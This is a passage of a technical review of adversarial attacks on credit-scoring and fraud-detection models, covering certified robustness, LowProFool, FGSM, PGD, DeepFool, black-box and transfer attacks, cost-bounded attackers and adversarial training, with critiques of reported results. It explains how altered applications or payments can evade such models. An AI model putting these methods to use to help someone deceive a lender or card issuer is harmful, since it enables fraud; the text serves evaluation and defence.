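Kantchelian and colleagues had earlier tried adversarial training on boosted trees. In each of 1,000 rounds, they added copies of all the training images, with up to 28 of 784 pixels altered to evade the model. The hardened model was slightly more accurate and much harder to evade by changing a few pixels, but it was easier to evade by every other measure, including total change and largest single change. Their solver could not finish on the hardened model within a day, so its robustness figures come from the best evasions found in an hour and are not proven.

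The choice of budget is thus part of the guarantee. Most methods for training robust trees assume a limit on the largest single change, which lets them check each feature separately. A limit on the total change can't be split into separate limits for each feature. If the total budget is 0.5 over two features, capping each at 0.5 would allow a total change of 1, while capping each at 0.25 would rule out a change of 0.5 in one feature alone. Hossain and colleagues handle the total exactly by tracking how much of the budget each row has left as it moves down a tree.

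Their method, CERBO, does so for the opposite purpose. It trains boosted trees so that refused people can reverse the decision within a set budget, which researchers call recourse. For each person, it chooses one region per tree that is reachable within the budget and compatible with the regions already chosen, then adds up the lowest values the trees can give there. If the sum is positive, the person has a certified route to approval. In simulated deployments on credit, income and bail data, CERBO guaranteed such a route to 70% of refused people in 11 of 12 settings.

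The model gives the same score whether an applicant really paid down a debt or only changed the record. So if a lender certifies that applicants have recourse, meaning they can get approved by changing certain features with manageable effort, it also certifies that anyone who can fake those changes with the same effort can evade the model. This is less of a problem if the lender verifies those features.

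### What the proofs leave out

A guarantee covers only changes within a budget that someone has to choose. Kireev and colleagues note that the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's exact costs to choose it. A lower limit on those costs is enough, because if the real costs are higher, the attacker can afford no more changes than the guarantee already covers. Attackers also differ in what they stand to gain, so a thief can afford to spend more on disguising a $2,000 payment than a $200 one. In their experiments, defences that treated every case as equally valuable could make a model weaker against attackers who took the value of each case into account.

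If the program omits a feasibility rule, such as the rule that a loan's instalment must match its size, it may return an evasion that no applicant could submit. A proof that no evasion exists is still valid despite the omission, because it covers every possible row and some impossible ones. It is more dangerous for the lender to wrongly treat a feature as immutable, because the proof then doesn't cover attackers who change it.

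The proofs also apply only to one fixed model. When the firm retrains it, the weights and cut-offs change and the certificate no longer applies. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can influence the new training data.

A proof of robustness covers only variations on known cases. Zaro retrained the network detectors with one family of attacks left out at a time and tested them on the missing family. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the random forest caught 76.2% of the unfamiliar attacks on average and XGBoost caught 40.2%, although the solver had certified that both would detect at least 99.8% of altered known attacks at a budget of 0.2.

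## Experiments with full knowledge of the model on public loan data

The formulas for a linear score give the smallest change that alters a decision, but not how many defaulters could make that change using features they control. Researchers study this by training their own models on public loan data and attacking them with full knowledge of the parameters. The results vary widely depending on which features the attack is allowed to change.

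### An attack meant to escape a loan officer's notice

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to adapt attacks on images to loan applications. In its example, a rejected applicant enters false information on a form that a bank employee may read. The employee would check the income closely but barely look at the number of pets. The paper's attack, LowProFool, therefore concentrates its changes on features that matter little to an expert.

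LowProFool looks for a change r to the row x that makes this sum small:

loss(x + r, wanted class) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖

The first term falls as the model's output moves towards the answer the attacker wants. The second term is a penalty that multiplies each feature's change by that feature's importance, v, and takes the length of the resulting vector. λ sets the strength of this penalty. The attack takes small steps that reduce the sum of the two terms and clips each feature to its range in the data. Among the altered rows that produced the answer the attacker wants, it keeps the one with the smallest weighted change.

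On a linear score, the smallest change by this measure moves each feature in proportion to its weight in the model divided by the square of its importance. The invented applicant from the previous section scored −0.6, with weights of 0.8 for income, −1.2 for debt ratio and −0.5 for card use. The shortest Euclidean change moved these features by +0.21, −0.31 and −0.13 standard deviations. If their importances are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the weighted attack changes them by +0.13, −0.11 and −0.73. This change is almost twice as long (0.75 against 0.39), but most of it is in card use, which the imagined expert ignores.

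Ballet and colleagues tested the attack on four credit datasets. For each dataset, they set aside 250 rows to attack and 50 for tuning, and trained a neural network on the rest.

| Dataset | LowProFool: success | DeepFool: success | FGSM: success | LowProFool: size of change (weighted) | DeepFool: size of change (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 94.0% | 100% | 19.2% | 0.344 (0.039) | 0.210 (0.076) |
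| Credit-card default | 85.6% | 99.6% | 58.8% | 0.061 (0.002) | 0.023 (0.005) |
| Australian credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0% | 0.710 (0.210) | 0.500 (0.263) |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0% | 0.124 (0.014) | 0.107 (0.024) |

The success rates are calculated over all 250 test rows, and any change in the model's prediction counts as a success. They include cases where the attack turned an approval into a refusal, which no applicant wants. With so few rows, a rate of 94% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

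DeepFool reversed nearly every decision of Ballet and colleagues' networks with small changes, so the networks were easy to evade. This suggests that FGSM's zeros on the same networks came from how they applied it, and the zeros are therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that FGSM does not work on tabular data. The Australian results also call for caution, because the average LowProFool change there was nearly twice the distance from an applicant to the most similar real applicant in the data, which is hard to call imperceptible.

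Ballet and colleagues represented the expert's knowledge by the absolute correlation between each feature and the outcome, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line. They chose it for simplicity and accept that other definitions are possible. It reasonably models a loan officer who checks only whether the main facts fit the decision, but it is a poor guide to what a lender checks.

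In *Predicting Loan Repayment* (2024), a worked analysis of 396,030 Lending Club loans, the interest rate has the strongest negative correlation with repayment. Lending Club sets that rate, so an applicant cannot alter it and an officer has no need to verify it. LowProFool penalizes changes to it heavily but still allows them. Applicants state their own income, and Lending Club verified either the amount or its source for 68% of those loans. An officer decides what to check partly by how easily an applicant could lie about it, which correlation with default does not measure.

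A loan officer can also notice when two entries disagree, such as the loan amount and the instalment, but LowProFool checks each feature's range separately. It also treats whole numbers as continuous. Ballet and colleagues dropped unordered categories, such as loan purpose, before training. No loan officer looked at the altered rows, so "imperceptible" here means that the change scores low on a formula.

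### Four attacks confined to six features

Instead of using a penalty, Niewzwaag and colleagues ban changes to all but six features in their Lending Club experiments. Four are numerical and describe income, debt and card use. The other two are categorical: the loan's purpose and the ZIP code. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool appear to change only the numerical features, since the mask doesn't allow fractional values for categories. Salt-and-pepper noise can also swap the purpose or the ZIP code for another valid value.

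FGSM and PGD have a budget of 0.1, and PGD takes 40 steps of 0.01, more than enough to use the full budget. Like DeepFool, they push the model towards predicting "fully paid". The table gives results for models without adversarial training, averaged over five test folds of about 62,600 loans each.

| Test rows | Logistic regression: AUC | Recall of defaulters | Neural network: AUC | Recall of defaulters | Transformer: AUC | Recall of defaulters |
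|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.904 | 0.758 | 0.901 | 0.773 | 0.905 | 0.759 |
| FGSM | 0.862 | 0.650 | 0.873 | 0.698 | 0.868 | 0.656 |
| PGD | 0.862 | 0.650 | 0.872 | 0.697 | 0.868 | 0.656 |
| DeepFool | 0.870 | 0.562 | 0.878 | 0.751 | 0.856 | 0.505 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.861 | 0.737 | 0.855 | 0.748 | 0.864 | 0.739 |

FGSM and PGD have the same effect on the logistic regression because its score is linear. The model still classifies 83.9% of repaid loans correctly under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, so the attacks altered only the defaulters' rows. Each fold has about 12,300 defaulters, and the model caught about 9,300 of them before the attacks. FGSM gets about 1,330 of those 9,300 past the model, a success rate of 14%, and DeepFool gets about 2,410 past it, or 26%.

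DeepFool harms the logistic regression much more than FGSM when measured by recall, but FGSM does slightly more harm when measured by AUC. The measures disagree because the two attacks change defaulters' scores differently. Suppose three defaulters have scores of −2, −0.1 and +0.4, and the lender approves at zero or more. An FGSM attack that adds half a point moves them to −1.5, +0.4 and +0.9. One more defaulter gets a loan, and all three now rank above more of the good payers. DeepFool moves the first two just over zero, if their features can change enough, and leaves the third alone because it already has a passing score. Two more defaulters get loans, but their scores are so close to the threshold that about 84% of good payers still score higher. Recall therefore matters more to a lender who approves or refuses at a fixed threshold, and AUC to one who sets interest rates from the whole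 ranking.

DeepFool succeeded only 26% of the time, although on a linear score with no limits on its changes it would get every defaulter through. Niewzwaag and colleagues aim to keep altered rows within a plausible range, so the most likely explanation is that the four numerical features reach their limits before the model's decision changes. Ballet and colleagues, who let DeepFool change every numerical feature, reported a 99.6% success rate on Lending Club data. The two studies use different models and count successes differently, but the size of the gap suggests that results depend heavily on which features the attack can change.

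These figures are not a reliable basis for ranking the neural network against the transformer. In further cross-validation runs by Niewzwaag and colleagues, recall under DeepFool was 0.644 for the neural network, compared with 0.751 in the main results, and 0.602 for the transformer, compared with 0.505. The transformer was the easiest of the three models to evade in the main results, but logistic regression was the easiest in the further runs, with a recall of 0.561.

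While choosing their budget, Niewzwaag and colleagues also ran the attacks and let them change every feature. At a budget of 0.1, AUC was 0.78 under FGSM and 0.74 under PGD. At 0.2, it was 0.57 and 0.36. They do not name the model, but it cannot be the logistic regression, because 40 steps of PGD would have been enough to match FGSM on that model at both budgets. It is probably the neural network, which they call their baseline. If so, PGD at a budget of 0.1 lowers that network's AUC by about 0.16 when it can change every feature and by about 0.03 when it can change only the features a borrower might. The larger drop comes partly from rows that no one could submit, with fractional categories and arbitrary changes to credit history.

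### How the choice of loan file affects the damage

An AUC of 0.90 is surprisingly high for predicting loan defaults from an application. When Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the whole study on loans from Prosper, another American lending platform, their models reached only 0.70 to 0.71 on unaltered rows. The model in K-Dense's *LendingClub OOT Default Prediction Report* (2026), a company's analysis of 36-month Lending Club loans, reached 0.708 using only information available when each loan was made.

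The ZIP codes in the 396,030-loan file may account for the difference. The file in *Predicting Loan Repayment* has the same number of loans as the one Niewzwaag and colleagues used, and the same columns have missing values in the same proportions. According to Lending Club's data description, the data include only the first three digits of each borrower's ZIP code. Yet this file has full street addresses, which look invented because the ZIP code 05113 appears in South Dakota, West Virginia, Utah and Vermont. Jovian's *Keras API Project Exercise*, a teaching notebook with the same description of the columns, describes its Lending Club file as a "special version" prepared for the exercise. If whoever made the addresses tied the ZIP codes to the loan outcomes, a model could use the ZIP codes to predict those outcomes.

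The effects of salt-and-pepper noise, which is undirected, support the same conclusion. On the Lending Club file, the noise lowered the logistic regression's AUC from 0.904 to 0.861, as much as FGSM did. On Prosper, where noise could alter the same four numerical features, the loan's purpose and the borrower's state, AUC fell only from 0.702 to 0.700. The ZIP code was the main feature that noise could alter in the Lending Club study but not in the Prosper study. Retraining the Lending Club models without it would show whether it explains the difference.

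If the models do lean on the ZIP code, the Lending Club results understate what a gradient attack could do to a real lender, because much of the score would rest on a feature that the attack never moves. On Prosper, the attacks removed a larger part of the models' advantage over chance:

| Model | Lending Club: AUC before and after PGD | Advantage over 0.5 lost | Prosper: AUC before and after PGD | Advantage over 0.5 lost |
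|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904, 0.862 | 10% | 0.702, 0.666 | 18% |
| Neural network | 0.901, 0.872 | 7% | 0.698, 0.587 | 56% |
| Transformer | 0.905, 0.868 | 9% | 0.711, 0.643 | 32% |

DeepFool did even more damage on Prosper, where it lowered the neural network's AUC to 0.545 and the logistic regression's to 0.635. It was therefore worse than FGSM for the logistic regression by AUC as well, whereas on Lending Club FGSM had lowered that model's AUC more. The Prosper test folds hold only about 3,900 loans, and the neural network's AUC under DeepFool had a standard deviation of 0.061 between folds.

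The experiments on both datasets also give the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The attacks change income and the debt ratio independently, although Lending Club calculates the ratio from the stated income. They also leave the interest rate and the platform's risk grade unchanged, although the altered application might have received a different rate.

### Adversarial training and the need to attack the trained model afresh

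Niewzwaag and colleagues then adversarially trained each type of model, using each attack separately, then a mixture of all four. They conclude that adversarial training sharply improves robustness when the test attack matches the training attack. For logistic regression, the recall of defaulters was as follows:

| Training rows | Recall: unaltered rows | Recall: FGSM rows | Recall: DeepFool rows |
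|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.758 | 0.650 | 0.562 |
| With FGSM | 0.710 | 0.868 | 0.745 |
| With PGD | 0.745 | 0.899 | 0.768 |
| With DeepFool | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.768 |
| With all four | 0.746 | 0.834 | 0.759 |

The model trained with FGSM catches 71.0% of defaulters who submit honest applications and 86.8% of those who attack, so a defaulter facing this model would do better not to attack.

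An FGSM attack computed from the model's own weights cannot raise recall. Over the mutable features, it raises a defaulter's score by at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) and never lowers it. It can therefore move refused defaulters across the threshold to approval but cannot move approved ones back, so recall must stay the same or fall. Here recall rose by 0.158, which means almost 1,950 more defaulters were refused per fold.

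Barring a programming error, the test rows must therefore have been made using some other set of weights. The study's design suggests that these were the clean-trained model's weights. Niewzwaag and colleagues evaluate every trained model on five test sets, one clean and four attacked, but do not say which model's gradients they used to make the attacked ones. If they made the rows once against the clean-trained model and then reused them, that would explain the pattern, because the rows would fool that model but would not be designed to fool a retrained one.

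Niewzwaag and colleagues partly explain the rise. FGSM and PGD move the mutable features by a fixed amount, they write, so the trained model learns to recognise the shift. Only defaulters are shifted in the test rows, and if the training rows were built the same way, the model can use the shift to identify defaulters. A linear model can do this by reversing the sign of a weight. The weight on at least one mutable feature must have changed sign, because otherwise the old shift would still help the applicant.

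An attacker who knows the new weights would change some features in the opposite direction. Suppose that training changes the invented model's weights to −0.6 for income, +0.2 for debt ratio and −0.1 for card use, and that a defaulter scores −0.10. The old FGSM attack, with a budget of 0.24, raises income and lowers the other two features. This now lowers the score to −0.27, so the defence seems to work. A new attack with the same budget lowers income and card use and raises the debt ratio. The score rises to +0.12, and the lender approves the loan even though the applicant looks poorer and more indebted.

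Whatever the type of model, an attacker can always leave a row unchanged, so the best attack within a budget can never improve the model's performance. The results for the transformer trained with FGSM break this rule by a wide margin, with an AUC of 0.901 on unaltered rows and 0.980 on attacked ones. The Prosper results break it too, with the neural network trained with PGD scoring 0.703 on unaltered rows and 0.822 on attacked ones. The Prosper replication uses the same test procedure and has the same weakness, although Niewzwaag and colleagues take it as confirmation that matched training is the strongest defence.

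They trust the gains from DeepFool training more, because DeepFool's small changes lie close to the decision boundary and leave no fixed shift to recognise. But the logistic regression trained this way also catches slightly more defaulters on DeepFool rows than on unaltered ones, and considerably more on FGSM rows, so the test has the same flaw. The defences may still make the models somewhat harder to evade, but these figures cannot show by how much.

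Salt-and-pepper noise avoids this problem because it does not depend on any model's weights. It therefore gives the study's fairest comparison of models with and without adversarial training, and the benefit is small. Training with the noise raised AUC on noisy rows from 0.861 to 0.863 for the logistic regression, from 0.855 to 0.873 for the neural network and from 0.864 to 0.879 for the transformer. Recall of defaulters on those rows fell slightly for all three models.

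A proper test of the logistic regression would calculate the worst case directly from the trained weights, using the formula for a linear score, without running an attack. Ignoring the limits on each feature's range would only make the result pessimistic. For a neural network, the researcher has to run PGD or DeepFool again on the finished model, preferably from several starting points.

Other studies of credit models report smaller gains from adversarial training, or gains with drawbacks. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, which uses FGSM and PGD at a budget of 0.05 on credit and fraud data, found only a partial recovery. *Security and Robustness of Automated Credit Decision Algorithms*, a student thesis from Aalborg University, found that simple retraining on attacked rows reduced the vulnerability of credit models but did not remove it. In its tests, XGBoost predicted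 better than logistic regression but was significantly less robust.

Straus, Andreev and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining to defend*, found that adversarial training made a neural network for peer-to-peer loans more resilient to attack but less accurate on clean data. They added a switch based on SHAP values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each feature. When an application's contributions look like those of an attacked one, the switch sends it to the adversarially trained network. Compared with adversarial training alone, this raised AUC on clean data by 0.054 with the same robustness under attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues' neural network lost only 0.004 to 0.006 of AUC on clean data after adversarial training with FGSM or PGD. An attacker with full knowledge would also know about the switch, so a worst-case test must attack the switch and the adversarially trained network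 together.

When an attack changes a borrower's stated income, the correct prediction may change too. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, avoid much of this problem by attacking the free-text descriptions that borrowers write for their loans. Small rewordings that kept the meaning could substantially change a transformer's output. Adversarial training improved robustness without reducing predictive performance, and in their economic analysis, robust models reduced the mispricing of loans. These results are for text and do not carry over directly to tabular data such as incomes and balances.

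*Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* (2025) proposes generating attacks inside the training loop to keep them up to date with the model. It applies this to card fraud, where the model's inputs are often features computed from raw payments. A fraudster can change the payment but has no access to the computed features. The method therefore translates each attack between payments and features during training, so that the model learns from changes a fraudster could make. The finished model still needs to be tested against a new attack, because its weights have changed since the last attack it trained on.

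## Experiments with attackers who see only the model's answers

An attacker without full knowledge of a model can use its scores, its decisions alone, or a surrogate model. Researchers report high success rates for all three methods on credit and fraud data, but many of those rates come from experiments in which attempts cost the attacker nothing.

### Three ways to attack an unseen model

An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time. The invented applicant from the earlier sections scores −0.6, with weights of 0.8 for income, −1.2 for debt ratio and −0.5 for card use. Raising income by 0.1 standard deviations lifts the score to −0.52, a rise of 0.8 per standard deviation. The attacker can learn all three weights from four queries, one for the original row and one for each feature, and then use the full-knowledge formulas. If the lender returns a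 probability of repayment p, the attacker first converts it into a score with log(p / (1 − p)).

A neural network's slopes change from row to row, so attacks such as zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) have to keep measuring them. On a tree, each trial change has to be large enough to cross a cut-off.

An attacker who sees only decisions can start with one row that the lender refuses and another that it approves. The decision changes somewhere on the line between them. Each query at the midpoint halves the remaining stretch, so ten queries locate a change to within a thousandth of the distance. The Boundary attack then takes small random steps and keeps those that stay approved and bring the row closer to the original refused row. HopSkipJump chooses its steps by trying many small random changes at the boundary and comparing the approved ones with the refused ones to estimate which direction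 crosses the boundary most directly.

An attacker who prepares the attack on a surrogate model doesn't need to query the target model until submitting the result, but does need data with known outcomes. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that labelled fraud records are hard for outsiders to get.

### Fitting image attacks to a credit model

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, tested three attacks from a public library, ZOO, Boundary and HopSkipJump, on an XGBoost model. They study fraud, but their detailed results come from the 1,000 German credit applications, where they treat rejected applications as frauds. They report similar results on the IEEE-CIS online payments and on a confidential dataset, but give no numbers for either.

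At first all three attacks failed on every row because the library treated a case as flagged only when its predicted risk exceeded 0.5. Fraud and credit models often use a much lower threshold because the events they predict are rare, and this one flagged anything above 0.192. The model rejected one applicant with a predicted risk of 0.275, but the library treated the row as already accepted and stopped. Once the attack used the right threshold, it reversed the decision by changing only the status of the applicant's current account, which lowered the predicted risk to 0.127.

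ZOO needed a further repair, because it had the 0.5 threshold built into the quantity it minimises. Cartella and colleagues replaced that quantity with

‖x′ − x‖² + r · max(p − τ, 0)

where p is the predicted risk of the altered row x′, τ is the model's own threshold and r sets the balance between the two terms. The second term reaches zero only when the model accepts the row. They also made the attacks correct invalid values at each step, by rounding whole numbers, removing negative amounts and choosing exactly one category from each one-hot group.

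LowProFool, which is meant to escape a loan officer's notice, discourages changes to the features that correlate most with the outcome. In their last change, Cartella and colleagues instead distinguish the features a person checks from those the model uses. If v is a feature's importance to the model, between 0 and 1, a change to a feature that inspectors check has a penalty weight of α + βv, and a change to any other feature has a weight of β(1 − v). With α and β both at 0.5 and an importance of 0.8, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The attack therefore tends to change features that matter to the model but that nobody checks.

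Cartella and colleagues attacked the 82 risky applications in the test set that the model had correctly flagged. They assumed that inspectors check 10 of the 20 original fields and that applicants cannot alter four, including age and credit history.

| | Boundary | HopSkipJump | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the library's threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success with the model's threshold | 100% | 100% | 100% |
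| Invalid values before correction | 47.6% | 87.0% | 1.6% |
| Checked fields changed, ordinary distance | 592 | 554 | 159 |
| Checked fields changed, new distance | 214 | 465 | 133 |
| The same, with the four fields fixed | 228 | 418 | 153 |

The perfect success rates mean little because the attacks could make changes of any size. An attack that starts from an approved row succeeds immediately if that row shares the applicant's fixed fields. The number of changed fields is more informative. The Boundary attack changed about seven of the ten checked fields per application with the ordinary distance and about three with the new one. ZOO changed about two with either distance, so the choice of attack mattered more than the new distance.

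The target model was also unusually strict. Its 82 correct refusals and 42.5% precision imply that it refused about 193 of the 300 test applicants, or nearly two in three.

### When an attack carries over to another model

Cartella and colleagues also tested whether their attack transfers to a fraud system in commercial use, whose details they keep confidential. They trained a surrogate model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted these to the system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted six, or 13.6%. With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 6% to 27%. They do not report how many of the 44 the system would have accepted unaltered.

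Why some attacks transfer and others do not is the subject of Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. Suppose the attacker makes a change of length ε in the direction that most increases the surrogate's loss. For small changes, the target's loss then rises by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where g is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. The size of g depends only on the target. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, tends to make it smaller, so it makes the target harder to attack from any surrogate. The cosine measures how well the surrogate matches the target. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, which gives the full-knowledge result.

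For the invented applicant, the shortest change that wins approval has a length of 0.39. An attacker's surrogate with weights of 0.9, −0.6 and 0.2 has the wrong sign for card use and the wrong proportions for the rest. The cosine between its weights and the real model's is 0.80, so a change in the direction of the surrogate's weights needs a length of 0.49, about a quarter more. A rough surrogate can therefore be good enough if the budget is somewhat larger than the minimum. For the same reason, attackers do better to use their whole budget than to stop as soon as the surrogate gives the wrong answer.

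Demontis and colleagues also consider how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the attacker had trained it on a different sample, which the formula leaves out. An attack on a very flexible surrogate may exploit a quirk of one training set that the target doesn't share. Simpler surrogates vary less and usually work better. The paper's experiments confirm these patterns on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, but include no financial data. The formula also assumes a target with a useful gradient, which a random forest lacks.

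Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested whether an attack on a linear model also fools a random forest. They trained a logistic regression on the 284,807 card payments and used FGSM to alter the frauds it caught. At a budget of 2.2, the model's recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56. They then gave the random forest 36 altered frauds that had fooled the logistic regression, and 34 of them (94%) fooled it too. The test set held about 98 frauds, of which the logistic regression had caught about 90 before the attack, so the attack got roughly 38% of those 90 past both models.

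The logistic regression is probably weaker than the fall in recall indicates. Fok and colleagues found that budgets above 2.2 did no further damage, and suggest that FGSM reaches a limit. But with a linear score, a longer step in the same direction always lowers the fraud score further, so rounding is a likelier cause. When the predicted probability of fraud rounds to exactly 1, the computed gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the row unchanged, whatever the budget.

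The 34 successes also do not prove that the forest shares the logistic regression's weaknesses. The attack moved all 28 anonymised columns by 2.2, often several times their original values. A forest trained on very few frauds labels most possible rows as genuine, so almost any large move might take a fraud out of the small region where the forest classifies it as fraud. Comparing the attack with random changes of the same size would help test this. Because the columns are anonymised, it is also unclear whether a thief could produce such rows.

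### How many attempts an attack takes

Kazoom and colleagues designed an attack for someone who sees only the model's decisions. It ranks features by their SHAP values, changes the most influential ones until the decision flips, and then halves the distance between the last refused row and the first accepted one. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values as long as the decision stays flipped.

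On a public dataset of credit-card applications, the attack succeeded in 97.4% of cases against logistic regression, 95.7% against a decision tree, 95.9% against a random forest and 95.8% against XGBoost. For comparison, Kazoom and colleagues list an earlier black-box attack by Agarwal and Ratha that succeeded in 60% of cases against logistic regression and 32% against a decision tree. The comparison is loose because the two studies attacked different trained models. Kazoom and colleagues also list a success rate of 79.8% for DeepFool, far below the figures in their source, Ballet and colleagues.

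Kazoom and colleagues say the attack needs few queries, but they report iterations, not queries. They allow at most ten iterations, and all four models average exactly ten, so no attack finished early. One iteration can involve several queries. By their own bound, the final stage alone can take as many queries as the number of features times the number of updates allowed for each, or 150 with 15 features and ten updates. Calculating SHAP values for an unseen model also requires running it on many altered rows, usually with access to its scores, and the iteration count doesn't appear to include those runs. An applicant who may apply three times a year could not carry out this attack directly, though they could try it on a surrogate model.

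Lunghi and colleagues start from the fact that any refused payment may get a stolen card blocked, so a thief cannot test the model without risk and has to make money while still learning what works. Their attack, FRAUD-RLA, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a reward. For each payment, the program receives the fixed details of the card and draws values for the features it controls from a probability distribution. The reward is 1 if the payment passes and 0 if not, and the program shifts the distribution towards values that have passed. It has no access to the features computed from the history of the account or the shop's terminal unless the experiment provides them.

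They compared it with mimicry, an attack that copies the statistical pattern of genuine payments and so needs a sample of them. The targets combined a trained classifier with a rule that rejects extreme values. The table shows the share of all submitted payments that passed, for a simulated dataset and for the anonymised card payments.

| Data and the attacker's control | Model | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
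|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all features | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated, all features | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, histories hidden | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, histories hidden | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Card payments, a quarter of features | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Card payments, a quarter of features | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

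In the last two rows, the attacker can see but not change another quarter of the features, and half are hidden. Lunghi and colleagues chose these features at random.

These rates include payments that would have passed without any attack. On the simulated data, the forest's recall for ordinary frauds was 82%, so it missed about 18% of them. The 28% that passed when the histories were hidden is therefore a modest gain for 4,000 attempts. The neural network had almost the same recall, 81%, but let nearly all the attack payments through, so recall on ordinary frauds did not predict how differently the two models would perform under attack.

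Lunghi and colleagues also balanced their datasets, so that half of all payments were fraudulent. With that balance, the forest's 95% precision on the simulated data means that it falsely flagged about 4% of genuine payments. An issuer that sees one or two frauds per thousand payments would struggle to handle that many false alarms and might raise its threshold, which would let more of the attacks through.

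### Money as the budget

Kireev and colleagues, who limit attacks by cost instead of distance, define two kinds of attacker. Their cost-bounded attacker has the same budget B for every case and looks for an altered row x′ that gets the wanted answer with

cost(x, x′) ≤ B

Their utility-bounded attacker considers what each case is worth and requires a minimum profit τ:

gain(x) − cost(x, x′) ≥ τ

Suppose it costs $250 to disguise a payment. A cost-bounded attacker with a budget of $300 would disguise a $200 payment and lose $50. A utility-bounded attacker with τ = 0 would not disguise that payment, but would pay up to $2,000 to disguise one of $2,000.

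Kireev and colleagues search for the changes in a network where each point is a feasible row. A link joins two rows that differ in one feature, and its length is the cost of that change. From the current row, the search moves to the linked row with the largest improvement in the model's score per dollar, and repeats. For a linear score with proportional costs, this is the same as choosing the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. The search requires the model's scores but not its gradients, so it works on tree-based models. Because it is greedy, it can miss the cheapest route. In a comparison with an exhaustive search, its median cost equalled the minimum and its average cost was 1.8 times the minimum, with a few cases above 100 times.

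They tested it on logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. The data were about 3,400 Twitter accounts (some run by bots), the IEEE-CIS payments and some 300,000 home-loan applications. For the payments, they assumed that a thief could change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of card for $20, and would gain the value of the payment.

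With a $10 budget, the attack reversed an average of 45% of the three models' correct decisions. With $30, it reversed 57%. A different card costs more than $10, so the attacks at the lower budget changed only the device and the email domain, for well under a dollar each time. Those two features therefore gave little protection against anyone willing to change them.

TabNet was the easiest of the three models to attack on the payments data. Evasion succeeded in nearly every case, with an average profit of $125. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was only 62% accurate.

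For the home loans, the average utility of a successful attack was between $400,000 and $600,000. Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as the attacker's gain, which fits a borrower who never intends to repay but greatly overstates what an ordinary applicant gains by making an application look better.

The same accounting applies to FRAUD-RLA. Against the forest, with all features under its control, its first 300 payments included 45 successes and 255 refusals. If each refusal cost a $20 card, the attacker would spend $5,100, or $113 per success. Over 4,000 payments, the attacker would have about 3,000 successes and 1,000 refusals, and the cost would fall to less than $7 per success. Whether the attack is profitable therefore depends on how soon the issuer notices the run of refusals or retrains its model.

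### Defences that ignore what a case is worth

A firm can make a model immune to these attacks by leaving out every feature that an attacker can change. For the Twitter accounts, Kireev and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%. For the payments it fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, and for the home loans from 68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing would score about 50%. Adversarial training is worth using only if it gives higher accuracy than leaving those features out.

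Kireev and colleagues trained TabNet against each type of attacker and then tested it against both. On the payments data, training against cost-bounded attackers also helped against utility-bounded ones, but with an assumed budget of $30 it reduced accuracy so much that dropping the features was better. On the home-loan data, the same training gave little protection against utility-bounded attackers, and a version trained for a budget of $4,000 increased their average profit. Training against utility-bounded attackers worked reasonably well against both types. Even when it allowed attackers a margin of $1 million, it cut their success rate on the home-loan data by 40% without reducing accuracy.

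A defence that assumes the same budget for every attack misallocates its protection. If it assumes that every thief will spend up to $30, it guards a $20 payment against thieves who would spend more than they could steal, and leaves a $2,000 payment open to a thief who spends $100. Suppose ten attacks succeed before the defence is added, nine on $20 payments and one on a $2,000 payment. If the defence stops only the nine small ones, the success rate falls from 100% to 10%, but the attackers still get 92% of the money.

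The reported rise in profit is hard to interpret because Kireev and colleagues define utility as an average over successful attacks only. In that example, ignoring costs, the average rises from $218 to $2,000 although the total falls from $2,180 to $2,000. A higher average after training therefore doesn't prove that the firm would lose more in total. The lack of protection on the home loans is a firmer result than the rise in profit.

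*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) tests an attack on a random forest that approves or rejects overdrafts at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. The attack keeps a population of altered overdraft requests and repeatedly varies and selects them. It favours requests that reverse the model's decision, stay close to the original, obey the bank's rules on valid data and ask for a large overdraft. Favouring large overdrafts steers the search towards the errors that would cost the bank most.

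An older attack on decision trees, extended to forests, reversed 75% of the bank model's decisions, but every row it produced broke at least one of the rules, so its real success rate was zero. The new attack found valid evasions for 8.45% of the overdrafts, about 13,000 altered requests. After Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the model on these, the same attack failed under similar conditions.

### Whether an altered row has to look normal

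Cartella and colleagues aim for changes that people will not notice, because many fraud systems send risky cases to human investigators. An investigator may still catch an altered row that gets past the model, and is more likely to if the attacker has changed the fields that investigators read.

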